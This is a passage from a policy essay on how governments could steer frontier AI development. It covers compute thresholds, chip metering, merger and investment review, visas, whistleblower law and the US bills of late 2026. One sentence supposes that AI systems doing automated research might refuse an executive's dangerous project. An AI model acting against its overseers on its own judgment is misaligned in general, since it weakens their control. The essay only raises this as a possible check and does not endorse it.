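Tadepalli's model never reaches full automation, because its human-only share keeps shrinking but never reaches zero. The last row of the table extends the formula to full automation. A human researcher would then add only as much as the same amount of AI labour, so the cost of the compute behind that labour would limit the researcher's pay. If every researcher walked out, the lab's output would fall by only 0.1 percent.

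Chip suppliers would gain the most leverage over the pace of AI development, provided labs couldn't easily switch between them. Investors would gain leverage too, because a lab could turn money into research without having to recruit more researchers. But a chip owner would also need an AI system good enough to do the research. If only one lab had such a system, it could bargain with several suppliers at once. If many labs had one, they would compete for the same chips, and suppliers could charge more.

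If AI research were fully automated, control over its direction would move to whoever instructs the AI systems. Today, an executive who wants to build something dangerous needs many skilled people to work on it, and some may refuse, resign or warn the public. With automated research, the executive might need only a few people with access to the systems, though the company's board, its cloud provider or a government could still step in. The AI systems could also refuse, but the company could try to train them not to.

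## What governments can do through each input

Governments can influence AI development through compute, money or people. Most laws on money and people are much older than frontier models and were written for other purposes, but several governments have written rules on compute specifically for AI.

### Training thresholds

A training threshold places extra duties on any developer that uses more than a set number of operations to train a model. It applies only to companies with enough chips to build a powerful model, and a company can work out in advance whether it will exceed the threshold.

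The European Union's AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 operations. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), the act presumes that a general-purpose model above that level poses a systemic risk, so its developer must assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents. The developer has two weeks to notify the European Commission, though it can argue that its model is less capable than the figure suggests. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine developers that break these rules.

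In the United States, President Biden's 2023 executive order required companies to report training runs above 10^26 operations. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and Congress has passed no replacement. California's SB 53 uses the same threshold, but its strictest requirements apply to developers that also have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These developers must publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks and report serious incidents to the state. The think-tank report *Regulating the Frontier* (AEI, 2026) says New York and Illinois also have frontier AI laws.

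Thresholds depend on companies reporting their own compute. Ansari found that the EU, the United States and Britain had no independent technical way to check these figures or detect undisclosed training runs.

### Why fixed thresholds wear out

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of 3 to 60 each year.

Suppose a model that takes 10^25 operations to train today is just capable enough to worry a regulator. At the low end of that range, the compute needed to train an equally capable model falls by two-thirds each year. The table also gives the number of H100 chips that could do the training in a month at 40 percent of their top speed.

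| | Operations needed for the same ability | H100s needed for a one-month run |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 10^25 | 9,600 |
| After one year | 3.3 × 10^24 | 3,200 |
| After two years | 1.1 × 10^24 | 1,100 |
| After three years | 3.7 × 10^23 | 360 |

After three years, a developer could match today's model with less than 4 percent of the compute that triggers the rule. At $2.50 per chip-hour, the cost of renting chips for the month would fall from about $17 million to about $640,000, which a small company could afford. To keep covering models that capable, a regulator would have to divide the threshold by 27. At the high end of the range, a single H100 could do the training in about 32 hours, though a rate that high may not last three years.

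If the largest training runs keep doubling in size every six months, they will be 64 times as big in three years. A threshold of 10^25 operations would then cover many companies far behind the frontier, so some researchers cited by Ansari want the EU to raise its threshold to 10^26.

A single compute threshold can't address both the risks of the newest, least understood models and the risk of a fixed ability, such as giving real help to someone making a biological weapon. For the first concern, the threshold should rise as the most advanced models use more compute. For the second, it should fall as better methods make the same ability possible with less compute.

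A training threshold also doesn't count the compute a model uses to reason before it answers, which can make the same model considerably more capable. And some developers may try to hide a training run or split it up.

### Reporting by data centres

Governments can check a developer's figures against those of the company that owns the chips. Biden's order also required reports on clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations a second, or about 100,000 H100s. Cloud companies can supply such information quickly because they already record chip-hours, power use and network traffic to bill their customers.

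Software can also help identify what a cluster is doing. Ansari describes classifiers that recognised AI training with 95 percent accuracy from signs such as power consumption and memory traffic. Those tests used ordinary workloads, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers on customers trying to disguise their workloads. Cloud records also don't cover a lab's own data centres, and if a customer uses several providers, none of them sees all of its work.

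### Checks built into chips

A chip that measured its own usage would let a regulator or a rival country rely less on what others report about its use. One design puts 10,000 small security blocks into each chip. Each block holds a usage allowance that runs down as the chip works, and the chip needs a new licence to continue once the allowance is used up. Each block would need at most 40,000 transistors, so together they would add at most 400 million, or half a percent of the 80 billion in an H100.

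H100s already have counters that record operations, but engineers designed them for debugging, and the chip's owner can access them through its firmware. Ansari considers them good enough for cooperative companies but weak against anyone determined to cheat. Ansari thinks a realistic aim is a chip that shows when someone has tampered with it, since no chip is likely to be tamper-proof. Nuclear inspectors work to a similar standard.

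The main problem is that such meters could take too long to introduce. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and another four years to get them into enough data centres. If the compute needed for a given ability fell threefold each year, it would fall by a factor of 420 to 6,600 over those five and a half to eight years. Developers might then be able to do a great deal with old chips that have no meters.

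Checking where a chip is would be easier than checking what it computes. The Chip Security Act, a bill in Congress, would require exported AI chips to have a way to verify their location. Amodei supports it and two other chip bills, according to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

If countries didn't trust any of these methods, they could switch off their chips and let each other's inspectors confirm it. Barnett treats this as a last resort because it would also end the income from models already in use.

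### Merger review and foreign investment

Before a large merger in the United States, the companies must notify the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department and then wait, usually for 30 days. Deals that hire away a start-up's staff and license its technology generally avoid these requirements. Officials can still investigate, but by then the researchers have changed employers.

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority decided in 2024 that Microsoft's hiring of Inflection's team, together with its licence from Inflection, was a merger it could review. It then cleared the deal because it didn't expect the loss of Inflection to harm competition much. The European Commission also considered the deal a merger, but dropped the case after the countries that had referred it withdrew their requests.

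Even a tough regulator would have limited power here. It could block a licence, but it couldn't order Noam Shazeer to return to Character.AI. A company that couldn't get its deal approved could also hire the founders one at a time, as Meta did with Thinking Machines. The start-up's investors and remaining employees would then lose the licence fee, while the researchers would probably still join the company.

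Competition law can also hinder a slowdown, since rivals risk breaking the law if they agree to limit what they produce. Saunders noted in *AIPolitics 29* (September 2026) that Congress had already written an antitrust bill the labs had asked for. The AI bill about to get a House vote instead concerned who pays for electrical substations.

Governments can limit foreign investment to control whose money a lab may take. A committee of American government agencies, CFIUS, can review foreign stakes in American companies, and the president can block them. A full review takes about three months. Since January 2025 the Treasury has also banned Americans from investing in Chinese companies that develop models trained with more than 10^25 operations, with lower thresholds for some uses. This rule restricts capital but identifies its targets by compute, so it becomes less effective over time in the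 same way as the EU's threshold.

Blocking investment in a company also fails if the company can raise money elsewhere. MiniMax and Z.ai both raised funds by listing their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. Americans could presumably buy those shares too, because the Treasury's original rules exempted publicly traded shares.

### Duties in a company's charter

Governments can also influence how a company weighs profit against safety. Anthropic's status as a public benefit corporation lets its directors put safety ahead of shareholders' returns, but it doesn't let the public force them to. Under Delaware law, only shareholders can sue to enforce the directors' duty to balance the two, and in a listed company they must hold at least 2 percent of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Many of Anthropic's employees could meet that condition.

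State officials had more influence over OpenAI because it began as a charity and needed them not to object to its restructuring. In return, the attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained commitments in October 2025, including one that directors would consider only the company's mission, not shareholders' financial interests, when deciding safety and security questions. The negotiations took more than a year, and such an opportunity may not come again. Anthropic was never a charity, so no attorney general can withhold a similar approval.

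These duties cost the government almost nothing, and they could affect the direction of AI as well as its pace. They fail when the company's leaders agree that a risky decision serves its mission, because a court is unlikely to overrule them.

### Visas and foreign recruitment

American AI labs depend heavily on people from abroad. According to the White House report on AI talent, non-citizens earned 59 percent of the AI-related doctorates from American universities in 2022. The report also found that job postings for AI software skills grew by about 32 percent a year from 2015 to 2022, while the number of relevant doctorates grew by about 3 percent. A change in visa rules can affect hiring within months, whereas training more Americans would take many years.

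Recent US changes have mostly made hiring from abroad harder. In September 2025 President Trump imposed a $100,000 payment on new petitions for H-1B visas, the main visa for skilled workers, for workers outside the country. The order was to last a year unless he extended it. For 2026 the government also replaced the random lottery for these visas with one that favours higher pay, giving workers in the top wage band four entries and those in the lowest band one.

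A frontier lab can easily afford the $100,000 charge. If it pays a researcher $1 million a year, the charge adds 10 percent to the first year's cost, and the researcher gets the best odds in the lottery. For a university that pays a postdoc $50,000, it is two years' salary. Universities are exempt from the lottery, and many postdocs come on exchange visas that don't carry the charge, but the policy still favours rich companies. It also does little to stop foreign students already in the United States from switching to an H-1B, because the government exempted most of them from the charge.

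Other countries have tried to benefit. In October 2025 China introduced the K visa for young science and technology graduates, who don't need a job offer to apply. The European Union announced €500 million to attract researchers from 2025 to 2027, Britain set aside £54 million, and Canada promised a faster route for people with H-1B visas. These schemes cover every science, yet the EU's comes to about €167 million a year, less than the average yearly pay reported for Andrew Tulloch at Meta.

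Such sums could attract early-career researchers but won't attract many people who can lead a frontier training run. China has a better chance of recruiting them because it has its own frontier companies with large clusters. But most of the Chinese researchers who moved to American organisations have stayed, and a visa for young graduates gives them little reason to leave.

### Non-compete rules and whistleblowers

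Rules about leaving a job affect how quickly know-how spreads. The Federal Trade Commission tried to ban most non-compete clauses in 2024, but a Texas court struck down the rule that August, and the commission abandoned its appeal a year later. State law therefore still governs these clauses. In November 2025 the British government asked for views on limiting or banning non-compete clauses. Either change would affect the ones DeepMind uses.

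Whether a government should ban non-competes depends on its aim. A ban lets researchers move freely, which spreads good methods to more labs and lets staff threaten more credibly to leave over a policy they dislike. A government worried about safety would have reasons to want staff to have that leverage, but also reasons to want methods to spread more slowly, as they do under long non-competes.

Whistleblower protection stops a company from punishing staff who tell officials about a danger, which one well-placed person can do quickly. Ordinary whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report breaches of the law, so they do little for staff who report something dangerous but legal. California's SB 53 partly fixes this by protecting staff who report a catastrophic risk, but it covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage serious safety incidents. It may not protect a researcher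 who notices something alarming while training a model.

No law can protect the value of an employee's shares if their warning causes the price to fall. The warning also achieves little if the official who receives it has no power to act.

### Public compute for universities

Governments can also try to keep researchers in universities by giving them access to chips. In January 2023, an American task force proposed a National AI Research Resource and asked for $2.6 billion over six years, or about $430 million a year. Anthropic spent roughly that much on compute every four days in the third quarter of 2026. Britain's Isambard-AI, which opened in 2025, has about 5,400 Nvidia chips. If it were used for nothing else for two months, it could train a model that crosses the EU's threshold.

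Micah Musser, lead author of CSET's survey of AI researchers, warned against using public money to copy what companies already do. In *To promote AI effectively, policymakers must look beyond ChatGPT*, published in The Hill, Musser cited an estimate that safety work made up about 2 percent of AI research and argued that much of this work needs little compute. A modest public cluster could help safety research more than it could help a government compete with OpenAI.

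Public compute takes a few years to plan and build. It removes only one reason for researchers to leave universities, the lack of compute, and industry's top salaries are several times as high as academic ones. It may even train people for the labs, since a student who has run a large experiment on a public machine is more valuable to a company like Anthropic.

### The American proposals of late 2026

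By early December 2026, Congress had three serious proposals on frontier AI. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, without overriding stronger state laws.

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the original FRONTIER Act in July. It would have required independent audits and transparency reports, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. It came from a broader draft that covered developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue, ArcaMax reported. Trahan has since revised the bill without Obernolte's formal support, and it sets no binding federal safety standards.

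Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a draft bill from two House Democrats and one House Republican, goes furthest. It would put government evaluators inside the labs and make developers liable when their models' unintended actions harm third parties. It would also let CAISI, the government's testing centre, limit how fast a company's models improve or restrict the "inputs to the development of frontier models".

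Amodei published a rival outline at the end of November. It calls for risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the labs. A company would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. The government could block models that reached certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety. Amodei opposes a general pause.

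Only the SAFE AI Act explicitly mentions limits on inputs, but all four proposals depend on one or more of them.

| Proposal | Strongest power | Input it mainly relies on |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER | Blocking a dangerous model after outside audits | Talent, because audits need skilled people |
| MONITOR | Refusing approval for release | Capital, because an unreleased model earns nothing from customers |
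| SAFE AI | Limiting growth in ability, or the inputs behind it | Compute, the easiest input to limit |
| Amodei's plan | Delaying the use of new models in research | AI research labour, which could replace human talent |

A licence for release would not cover a lab's use of an unreleased model for its own research. The SAFE AI Act and Amodei's plan both cover use inside the company. The SAFE AI Act would also let CAISI require "meaningful human oversight" of AI research, which could stop a lab from automating it completely. If the law reserved some research tasks for people, it would also preserve some of the researchers' bargaining power.

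All of these proposals need evaluators who understand frontier models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) points out that mandatory testing works only if CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up with every release. The government would be competing for scarce evaluators with the companies it regulates, and the ordinary federal pay scale stops just below $200,000 a year, about a fifth of what a frontier lab pays a typical researcher.

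Timing is another weakness of the SAFE AI Act. Most of it would take effect 18 months after it became law, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. Tadepalli's central estimate is that AI would also take about 18 months to go from doing half of research tasks to doing 99 percent of them.

Congress may also take a long time to pass anything. Eleven AI bills had left committee by mid-September, but none had reached the House floor (Saxena 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). Democrats take control in January, but any bill must still survive a presidential veto (Londono 2026, *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*). The White House can move faster. Its SI Force gave frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors.

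### The charge of regulatory capture

*Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". Regulatory capture means that an industry, or its biggest companies, shapes the rules for its own benefit. If audits cost $10 million a year, Anthropic would hardly notice the expense, but a start-up with a yearly budget of $50 million would spend a fifth of it on them.

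Sacks had made a more specific complaint in October about a draft bill that Anthropic was circulating in Congress. The draft treated models above 10^25 operations as frontier models, and Sacks said it would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley", as 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reported. Sacks has a point about compute, since the cost of 10^25 operations keeps falling and a fixed threshold would apply to smaller and smaller companies.

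Amodei's defenders can answer that small companies should be exempt, and Lawfare notes that he has repeatedly asked for lighter rules for companies away from the frontier. A revenue threshold like the one in FRONTIER's parent draft would protect most start-ups whatever happened to the price of compute. The waiting period is also a poor way to entrench a leader, because it would apply to the companies with the best models and give smaller rivals more time to catch up.

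Safety advocates had the opposite complaint about Anthropic's draft. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) argued that it was weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make a dangerous release harder to prevent. Anthropic promised to revise it, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026). A company can capture regulation by getting either weak or expensive rules, so Sacks and Hashim could both be right about that draft. The November plan is stricter, and the charge of regulatory capture fits it less well.

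Sacks has also told the labs that they can slow down without a law. Saunders quotes his September reply to Amodei: "Go ahead, you guys are the frontier." But a lab that slows down alone falls behind the others, and an agreement between them might break competition law. Amodei's interest in the outcome is a good reason for Congress to write the rules itself, as Noah (2026) urges in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, rather than to have no rules.

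### The easiest input to govern

Many people who want to regulate AI start with compute because officials can find, count and withhold chips. This approach can work even if compute isn't the input that contributes most to progress. If frontier training requires large clusters, a government that controls the clusters can stop the training, however talented the researchers are.

Critics reply that convenience is a poor reason to choose a target. Musser cited the CSET survey to argue that policymakers were overestimating what they could achieve through compute. Musser favored admitting more skilled immigrants, but accepted that this was politically harder than buying chips or blocking their sale.

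Part of this disagreement comes from different aims. Musser wanted to promote useful AI research, which governments can do by helping people come, study and stay. Governments have far fewer acceptable ways to reduce the supply of researchers. A democracy can refuse visas, but it can't easily forbid its own citizens to study neural networks. For a government that wants to slow AI down, restricting compute is therefore more practical than restricting talent, even if talent matters just as much.

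Which compute a government limits also matters. *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that delaying one pre-training run by six weeks, while other research continues, would postpone dangerous abilities by only two or three days. A 60- to 90-day waiting period for every new model would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. These are medians from a model with wide uncertainty, but it makes sense that delaying one run achieves little if the lab can keep experimenting.

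Lifland would cap the compute that labs use for research, while Amodei prefers limits based on what a model can do and how safe it is. A cap is easier to check because officials would count chip-hours instead of arguing about whether a model is safe. But it would slow harmless research as well as dangerous research unless it made exceptions, and a lab could dispute which chip-hours counted as research. Amodei's limits target the danger more directly, but they depend on tests that nobody fully trusts yet.

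Barnett expects that any restraint lasting more than a few months would require some restrictions on research as well as on compute, because better methods would otherwise keep reducing the compute that a dangerous model needs. One option is to keep track of leading researchers and interview them regularly about their work. This would be feasible because the group is small, and a country would struggle to recruit many of them into a secret programme without anyone noticing. But this monitoring would be far more intrusive than counting chips, and it would stop working if AI systems could do the research themselves.
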